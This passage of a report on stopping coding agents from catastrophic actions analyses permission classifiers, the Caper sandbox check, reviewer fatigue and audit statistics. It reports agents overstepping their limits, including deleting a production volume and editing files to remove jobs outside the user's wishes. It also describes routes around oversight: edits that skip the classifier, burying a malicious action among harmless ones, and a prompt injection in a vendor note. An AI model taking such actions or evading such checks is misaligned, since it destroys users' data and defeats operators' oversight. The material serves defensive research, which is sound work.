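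These results suggest that the classifier misses around 10% of clearly forbidden, obviously dangerous commands, and that its miss rate rises steeply as the user's wishes become less clear. An operator could reduce the miss rate by writing down what the agent may access or change, which takes far less effort than training a better classifier.

### Actions that skip the check

In the test by Ji and colleagues, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. These edits included 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions the agent attempted, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions.

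This happened because the agent sometimes couldn't find the command it would normally use to cancel a job or delete a stored object. It then edited the file that recorded the jobs or objects to remove the entry. The classifier might have blocked the command, but it never received the edit. The agent used whatever tool was available, and Ji and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to evade the check.

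The 36.8% is probably too high for ordinary work. The benchmark used files in place of real cloud services, so removing a line from a file counted as deleting the object it represented. Deleting an object from a real storage service would require a command or network request, which the classifier would judge. But some project files do control live systems. A server may reload its settings whenever a file changes, and some companies define their databases and networks in files that automated tools apply. If an edit to such a file deletes a database, version control can restore the file but not the database.

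Anthropic has closed part of this gap, according to its current documentation. The classifier now reviews edits to certain protected files and checks whether code that the agent commits would leak secrets when it runs. But it still doesn't review every action. A user's narrow allow rules take effect before the classifier runs. In a feature called Code Mode, the classifier examines the agent's program once before it starts, but not each tool call that the program makes.

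Codex leaves more actions unchecked by design. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that its default setup reviews only requests that reach outside the workspace and relies on a sandbox (a closed-off environment) to contain everything else. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but not the files inside the workspace.

### Effects that the command does not show

Even when a classifier sees a command, the text may reveal little about what the command will do. Programmers often type "make clean" to remove temporary files before rebuilding a program. The command runs whatever steps are listed under "clean" in the project's Makefile. Those steps might delete a folder of temporary files in one project, and the source code and its whole history in another. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart, because the text is identical.

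Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command in the sandbox with the network switched off and records what happens. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys the command read. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

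To test this, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced auto mode in Claude Code, 6.9% did. On a more varied set of 682 tasks from another benchmark, the rate fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so these are not the error rates its users would get. Caper used the same model, so the comparison is fair.

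The twins show that the improvement came from the report. In the researchers' own setup, a language model that read the whole conversation but no report let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. As with the downloaded scripts in the earlier invented example, better evidence reduced both kinds of error, which no change of threshold could have done.

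The evidence had to come from a real run. When the model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files named in it, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The judge also had to be good enough to use the report. With a weaker model as the judge, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Running commands early added little delay. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and each task cost about a fifth of a cent more. A hostile tool could still detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt in this way.

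Caper can only undo changes inside its sandbox, so it has to cut off the network. At PocketOS, the damage happened on Railway's servers. Caper would have recorded an attempt to connect to Railway, but not the deletion that would have followed, because only Railway's own system could have shown what the volume held.

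## How many actions can people review, and how reliably?

At 30 seconds a review, one person can judge 4,800 actions in a 40-hour week. If the operator sends every flagged action to a person, the number of flags can't exceed the audit budget B. Catastrophic actions are so rare that nearly all flags are false, so a classifier with false-block rate α produces about αT flags over T actions. The false-block rate can therefore be at most about B/T, which is 0.48% for a million actions and one reviewer-week.

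Applied to the earlier example, with ten catastrophic proposals in a million actions, the error rates of Anthropic's classifier give these workloads:

| What a person reviews | Reviews | Time at 30 seconds each | Catastrophic actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that both stages would block (0.4%) | 4,000 | 33 hours | 8.3, or one in 480 |
| Everything the fast filter flags (8.5%) | 85,000 | 708 hours | 9.3, or one in 9,100 |

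Moving from the first row to the second takes 675 more hours, about 17 working weeks, and lets a reviewer see one more catastrophe.

Thirty seconds per review is realistic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed people as they approved or refused an agent's requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of the agent's actions. But the table counts only the catastrophes that reach a reviewer, and a tired or hurried reviewer may approve most of them.

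### What 1,053 testers let through

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers hired by a research company for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

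Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the person approved, while people stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either of them can block a command, together they stop 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore gains about half a percentage point. If the person can overrule the classifier, they stop only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13.0%. **The same reviewer either adds almost nothing or removes most of the protection, depending on who has the final say.**

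The 13.0% figure is probably too pessimistic, because the testers didn't know what the classifier had decided. A prompt that says "blocked as dangerous" might make people more careful, though the effect could fade after a few hundred false alarms. Still, the figures are a reason to limit users' ability to overrule the classifier. Auto mode now has "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier never approves, such as sending secrets to outside addresses. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

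People also stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, although six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Anthropic paid for this study of its own product and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't protecting their own work, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". A company's database administrator would presumably be more careful. But the test commands were plainly dangerous, and many dangerous commands in real use are harder to recognize.

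The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and some of the drop could come from careless testers clicking through more prompts. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they stopped very few even early on.

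In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. This high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse some requests, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a permission prompt does.

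Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm the user had not explicitly requested. It rated the harm as serious, at the level of deleting production data or worse, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the testers' performance. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may work on different systems, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the classifier caused.

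Manual approval also leaves many actions unreviewed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. If catastrophic actions are as common in those sessions as in others, even a perfect reviewer would miss a quarter of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had approved actions automatically.

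### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied the same failure in people who search for rare things, and call it the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment of this kind, by Wolfe and colleagues. Searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of the images.

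Searchers might miss rare targets more often because they become worse at telling them from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before they say "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, searchers' decision threshold shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change.

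A reviewer who sees few dangerous commands needs more evidence before blocking a command, like a classifier with a raised blocking threshold. This keeps overall accuracy high but doesn't account for how much more harm a miss does than a false block.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the shift between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so experience doesn't seem to prevent it. Telling people after every decision whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be below 1.8.

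In most of those experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases. A reviewer of the fast filter's flags would see a catastrophe in about 0.01% of cases, and the little evidence on rates that low looks bad. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found very poor detection of the rarest items. Reading a command is also a different task from searching an X-ray image. The dangerous part may be in plain sight, which should help, or missing from the text, in which case reading more carefully won't reveal it.

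Repetition is a second problem, because people handle routine decisions quickly and by habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites early evidence that most oversight of coding agents works this way. In a survey of 107 software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. One interviewee objected that reviewing defeats the purpose of a fast agent when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

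People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. An attacker can exploit both this trust and reviewers' fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue would do to a blocker. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a capacity of C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability is 60% by the 45th review and reaches the floor at the 65th. Turan ran this on 125 difficult agent actions and varied the share that went to the reviewer:

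| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Past a certain point, sending more actions to a person makes the system less safe. In the same simulation, with a review capacity of 25 actions, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time. A guard that escalated only 26% stopped it every time, until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

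Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to real reviewers. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the assumption about fresh reviewers is less realistic than the one about fatigue. The simulated reviewer starts at 100%, while the testers started at about 17%. Preventing fatigue would leave most of that gap.

### Do the usual remedies work?

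Asking people fewer questions may not be enough by itself to make their reviews reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. When a model approved the routine actions and sent people only ten, including all seven that went too far, they blocked 53.9%.

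A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They did worst, blocking about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. The few "never" rules worked every time they applied. An operator who already knows that an agent must never delete a production database should make that a fixed rule, because a person asked at the time may well approve the deletion.

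Yan's test was mild. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, targets were not rare (seven of the 18), and some of the unrequested actions were welcome. In the rule-writing group, 31 people had rules that made the assistant ask about phoning the airport, and all of them approved the call. The study therefore shows only that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better judgement.

Having people review larger decisions looks more promising, given how often users reject plans. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, placed a few checkpoints inside long agent tasks instead of one check at the end. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this, and tasks took 13.5% less time because people caught errors before the agent had built on them. The study did not measure harm. A checkpoint after an irreversible step comes too late to prevent it, and a plan leaves out actions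 the agent chooses later. The PocketOS agent decided to delete the volume only after it ran into a credential problem, so a user who reviewed its plan beforehand would not have seen the deletion.

Planted test cases make danger seem less rare to reviewers. Many countries require airport X-ray machines to project fake guns or explosives into images of real bags, and the machine immediately tells the screener afterwards that the threat was false. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a laboratory version in which people searched for a rare letter among similar ones. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68% to about 76%, with no reliable increase in false alarms.

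Planting targets helped people find only the real targets that resembled the planted ones. When people searched for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they got better at finding real Ts but not real Os. Planted database deletions would probably teach reviewers to notice database deletions, but might not help them notice a command that quietly switches off the backups.

The extra work would be manageable. To make one in ten of the fast filter's flags dangerous, an operator would have to add about 9,400 planted commands to the 85,000 real flags, which would take 79 hours to review. The operator could also use the planted commands to measure how often each reviewer misses dangerous ones, which is useful even if no reviewer improves. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

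Evidence on whether a second reviewer helps is also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairs of searchers and forced delays before answering. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which double reading, where two people check the same case, reduced the tendency to miss rare targets.

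How much a second reviewer helps depends on why the first one missed the danger. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look can catch them, but miss hard-to-see targets more consistently. If two of Anthropic's testers erred independently and either could block, they would stop 25% of the dangerous commands. Matching the classifier would take about 15 testers, and 15 people judging 4,000 actions each would need 500 hours. Two careful reviewers who each stopped 80% would together stop 96%, but only of the dangers that a reader can see in the prompt.

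Many prompts, like the one for the "make clean" command, omit the information that would show the danger. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of adding more evidence to the prompt. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer would need the file's history to spot the problem.

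Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
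| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving reviewers evidence cut unsafe approvals by more than half, the best result of any remedy here. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance, since the uncertainty interval for that difference includes zero. Unsafe requests were as common as safe ones, which removes the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets more often. Reviewers of a real agent would therefore probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests.

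In the same number of hours, people could review twice as many actions with the short description as with full evidence. To stop as many dangerous actions that way, the additional actions reviewed would have to be about two thirds as likely to be dangerous as the first ones. If the classifier ranks actions well, they will be much less likely than that, so it is better to review fewer actions with full evidence.

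### Which actions should a person approve?

People can prevent more catastrophes only by reviewing actions that the classifier would allow. If they review actions it has already blocked, they can recover useful work, but the only way they can affect safety is by letting a catastrophe through.

In Anthropic's system, the natural actions for people to review are those that the fast filter flags and the second stage releases. In the example, there are about 81,000 of these, including one catastrophe on average. Reviewing them all would take 675 hours. Reviewers as good as those with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study would prevent about 0.8 catastrophes on average, while reviewers as good as Anthropic's testers would prevent about 0.14.

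With 33 hours of review time, the operator has to choose 4,000 of the 81,000 actions. Choosing those with the highest scores helps only if the classifier's mistakes are among them. An overall score might rank those mistakes too low, because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented, not how dangerous the action was. A separate score for danger alone would put those actions near the top. They also suit human review, because the user knows best whether "clean up" meant overwriting the project's history, even though they may be poor at spotting a dangerous command.

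The choice of which actions to review should depend on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. Suppose one command has a 1% chance of destroying a day's work, and another has a 0.1% chance of destroying a year's work, or about 250 working days. The expected losses are 0.01 and 0.25 days, so a reviewer who can check only one should check the second, even though it is ten times less likely to go wrong. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

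Filtering by severity may even work better than the fast filter. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, 0.8% were irreversible. If the same share held in the example, a person could review all 8,000 irreversible actions in 67 hours. About one in 800 of them would be catastrophic, compared with one in 9,100 of the actions the fast filter flags. This works only if the system can recognise irreversible actions beforehand, which isn't always possible from the text of a command.

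This approach fits how people already check requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But reviewers may disagree about what counts as severe. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people might differ less or more than these simulated reviewers, but an operator should define what counts as severe in written rules before any prompt appears.

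People should review some unfamiliar actions even when the classifier gives them low scores, because its scores are least reliable for actions unlike its training examples, such as the Road Runner agent's trick in the corner of the screen. A good time to ask for a review would be the first time an agent uses a new cloud service or a newly found access token. People also seem to pay more attention to novel actions, since 64% of the practitioners said that they look harder at unexpected requests. But novelty quickly becomes less useful for choosing what to review. If reviewers approve the first deletion and the system then treats deletions as familiar, nobody reviews the second one.

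Finally, some actions can wait for review. Deleting an old storage volume is rarely urgent, so the agent can queue the request and carry on with other work. Someone can then judge it with the evidence at hand, in a short review session instead of in the middle of another task. If each session is limited to 50 requests, the 8,000 irreversible actions would fill 160 sessions. Delaying other actions can cause harm, such as when an agent pauses halfway through moving a customer's records.

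Reviewers could perhaps pick the most worrying request in each batch of 100 queued actions and hold it until its owner confirms it in writing, which might make reviews more reliable. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when searchers had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect returned in another study that added a yes-or-no decision afterwards. An airport can't use this method because it would mean a false alarm for every bag without a weapon. For the 8,000 irreversible actions, it would mean 80 confirmations. The reviewer would still have to read all 8,000, so the method would not reduce the amount of reading.

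## What can a fixed number of audits prove about each later action?

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen actions and find no catastrophe that the blocker missed. At a risk tolerance of 1%, they can justify relying on the blocker for only about 33 more actions. If they had instead checked each action before allowing it to run, 10,000 audits would have covered 10,000 actions. Random audits therefore take a great deal of reviewer effort to justify leaving an agent unattended, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each audit.

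### The rule of three

If the escape rate is q, a randomly chosen action has a probability of 1 − q of being clean, meaning that it is not a catastrophe that got past the blocker. The chance that N such actions are all clean is (1 − q)^N. A very small q would make a clean run almost certain and a large q would make it almost impossible. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of q at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

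(1 − q)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the limit is

q ≤ 3/N

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean audits, the escape rate is probably no higher than 0.03%. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6.

To stay within a risk tolerance of δ over T actions, the operator needs an escape rate of at most δ/T. With an audit budget of B, all of it spent on clean audits, the operator can show this only if 3/B is no larger than δ/T, so

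T ≤ δB/3

With B = 10,000 and δ = 1%, T is 33. Each unattended action therefore requires about 300 audits, and a million of them would require about 300 million.

A Bayesian calculation gives a longer horizon. It starts from a *prior*, which describes how likely each escape rate seemed before the audits. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next T actions are all safe after B clean audits is (B + 1)/(B + T + 1). That chance stays above 99% for 101 actions. The two answers differ because the rule of three uses the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the audits, about 3/B, while the Bayesian calculation averages over all rates, and their average is about 1/B.

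The uniform prior is also an odd description of ignorance, since it gives only one chance in 100,000 that the escape rate is below one in 100,000. An operator with good reasons to trust the blocker could choose a more favourable prior and get a longer horizon. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how much of the final confidence comes from the prior. In their example, an engineer tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million hours without one. With one of the priors they tried, the engineer had to believe before the test that the chance of running for a million hours without a failure was already 46%.

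An operator can also do without a prior by judging the whole procedure. Suppose the operator deploys the agent only if all B audits are clean. A dangerous system will rarely pass, and a very safe one will rarely fail afterwards. The chance that a system passes and then causes a catastrophe within T actions is

(1 − q)^B × [1 − (1 − q)^T]

This is highest when q is about 1/B, where it equals roughly T/(2.7B). With 10,000 audits it stays within 1% for about 270 actions, whatever the true escape rate. But this figure includes systems that fail the audit and so never get the chance to cause harm, which makes it less informative about a system that has already passed. All three horizons grow in proportion to δB, and none is close to a million actions.

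### Three thousand catastrophes

Testing the blocker only on catastrophic actions takes fewer tests, but reviewers must first find those actions. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate β is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 catastrophic examples without a single miss. If one proposed action in 100,000 is catastrophic, reviewers would have to read about 300 million actions to find that many. This would take about 7.6 years without a break at 0.8 seconds per action, the time a judgement took in Pong, or about 62,500 40-hour working weeks at 30 seconds per action.

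Both methods need 3/(pβ) reviews, so the total is the same 300 million as before. Developers can keep using the collected examples with a new agent as long as its catastrophes resemble them, which is an advantage over measuring the escape rate. The old measurement becomes useless because the new agent may propose catastrophes more or less often than the old one.

A blocker with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still fail such a test 78% of the time because it would miss at least one of the 3,000 examples. Developers can plan for this by using a larger test, with about 4,700 examples to allow one miss or 6,300 to allow two.

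The published tests are much smaller. The table gives 95% intervals for some of the results in earlier sections. If the true rate were at the lower end of an interval, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a count at least as low would be equally rare.

| Test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's injury filter: misses on ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 0.01% to 0.3% |
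| Anthropic's two-stage classifier: misses on real overeager actions | about 9 of 52 | 8% to 30% |
| The same classifier: misses on artificial data leaks | 57 of 1,000 | 4% to 7% |
| The same classifier: false blocks on real tool calls | about 40 of 10,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Anthropic's August study: dangerous commands the classifier missed | 116 of 1,053 | 9% to 13% |
| Anthropic's August study: dangerous commands people stopped | 143 of 1,053 | 12% to 16% |
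| Claude Code on vague requests: misses | 13 of 24 | 33% to 74% |
| Codex on vague requests: misses | 78 of 84 | 85% to 97% |

The example with ten catastrophic proposals requires a miss rate of 0.1%, and the injury filter's test can't rule out a rate three times that high. The interval for the miss rate of Anthropic's classifier is 8% to 30%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that example could be from about 55% to 95%. The false-block rate is known much more precisely because harmless actions are easy to collect.

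These intervals allow only for chance and assume that the cases are independent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on each Claude model, and all 720 attacks failed. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.4% if the runs are independent, but about 4% if every run of a scenario ends the same way, because the test then contains only 72 independent cases.

### Aircraft and self-driving cars

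Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft. The usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no available method could show that complex software met such a standard. Even if the software did meet it, the designers would not know until the software had been in use for a very long time.

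Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so the wait would be 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 1.3 years.

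A catastrophe classifier can score thousands of stored actions in the time an agent takes to propose a few, so it seems to fit the exception. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program. For a blocker, human auditors do this checking.

Another old idea is to combine two unreliable parts. If two blockers missed catastrophes independently, each would need a miss rate of only 3.2%, because 3.2% of 3.2% is about 0.1%. Showing that a blocker meets that rate takes about 95 examples instead of 3,000. Both papers reject this shortcut for software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Developers can still use two blockers, but they have to test the pair as a single system, which again takes 3,000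 examples.

The same question arises for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

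A commenter in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepted the conclusion but asked why the fleet had only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the test would take 14 years instead of 400. A popular coding agent could gather experience at least as fast. But about 96 people would die over the 8.8 billion miles, so testing with customers' cars would cause the harm it is meant to measure. A quiet leak of source code may also go unnoticed, unlike a crash.

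Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear plants allowed designers to assume at best one failure per 10,000 demands on safety software, and relied on separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. For a blocker, a "failure on demand" is a miss. By that standard, an operator might one day justify a miss rate of 0.1%, but not the 0.001% that a hundred agents would need. Separate mechanisms like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions can provide the remaining protection.

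### Choosing which actions to audit

Reviewers can audit suspicious actions more often than others, as long as they correct for it by weighting each miss they find by 1 divided by the probability that they would have audited that action. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the actions into groups and choose a number of audits for each group. In *importance sampling*, they give each action its own probability of selection, usually based on a score.

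Suppose a blocker has let through a million actions, including 100 catastrophes. Ninety of the catastrophes are among the 20,000 actions with the highest danger scores, and the other ten are among the remaining 980,000. The operator doesn't know how many catastrophes there are or how they are distributed, and can perform 10,000 audits.

| How the reviewers spend 10,000 audits | Typical number of misses they find | Average estimate | Typical error |
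|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 100 | ±100 |
| 5,000 on high scores, 5,000 on low scores | 22 or 23 | 100 | ±47 |
| All on high scores | 45 | 90 | ±9 |

Splitting the audits halves the typical error, which would otherwise take about four times as many audits. Auditing only high-scoring actions gives an estimate that hardly varies from one sample to the next, but it covers only the misses among those actions. If the low-scoring actions contained 1,000 catastrophes instead of ten, the reviewers would still estimate 90 misses, with the same small sampling error.

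Even the split leaves a lot of uncertainty about low-scoring actions. The 5,000 audits of these actions will usually find no catastrophes, and by the rule of three, the group could then still contain nearly 600. Blockers probably do give some catastrophes low scores, for example when they misjudge what the user has agreed to.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines importance sampling with stratification and tests the methods on six classifiers. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen with the combined method were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a small breast cancer data set, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, but adding strata produced a 65% gain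 over random sampling. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone beat the combination.

The lowest error rate in their tests was 0.44%. To keep the total risk within 1% over a million actions, an agent needs an escape rate of at most one in 100 million per action. Even if the ninefold reduction in audits carried over to such rare events, proving this would still take 33 million audits instead of 300 million.

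Operators can also save audits by stopping early. But if they recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every audit and stop when it looks good, it will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which is about experts checking data set labels, uses *confidence sequences*, intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at them. The experts can concentrate on large groups with uncertain labels and stop once the interval is narrow enough. The interval remains valid even if they choose poorly what to check, though they waste effort.

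### Making failures more common

Reviewers can learn more from each audit if failures happen more often. One way to see more failures is to study weaker agents. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing produced almost no falls. Earlier versions had fallen far more often, and the researchers used those falls to train a network that predicts which starting positions are dangerous. They then tested the finished agent mostly from those positions and weighted the results to correct for oversampling them.

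To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, this method needed 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. In a driving simulator, the figures were 750 and 11,000. Random testing was also poor at comparing agents, because 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid never fell during random tests, so those 36 could not be ranked.

The method assumes that weak agents' failures are related to the strong agent's. If the network gives a low score to a dangerous position, the testers will rarely try it and usually underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. The assumption is less reliable for coding agents, since an early version might delete files by typing the wrong name, while a later one finds an access token and uses it on purpose.

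Other researchers make the agent itself less safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They changed the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

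The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer the original could give, or some harms will never be sampled, like the catastrophes in the unsampled low-score group. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in some of the original model's behaviour, but an answer that remains very unlikely may still not appear in a small sample.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reverse the change that safety training made to a model and continue in the same direction, past the original model, until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and how fast it changes, then extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly.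 In their main example, a model writes code to compare two secret tokens. Two thousand attempts usually produce no failures, and they point out that a count of zero does not give a failure rate. They note that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra gives a figure of 0.0% for attempts to get around its automatic reviewer.

Both methods start from a fixed prompt and examine a model's text, but an agent's catastrophic action may depend on dozens of earlier steps. They also measure how often the model fails rather than how often a blocker misses the failure. Developers could perhaps combine the two by running an amplified agent in a sandbox and having the blocker check the actions it proposes. This would produce catastrophic examples closer to the agent's own mistakes than those a person would invent.

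### Extrapolating from near misses

An operator who has seen no misses may still have seen near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each of many test questions would draw a harmful response. They rescaled the probabilities, fitted a line to the ten highest, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

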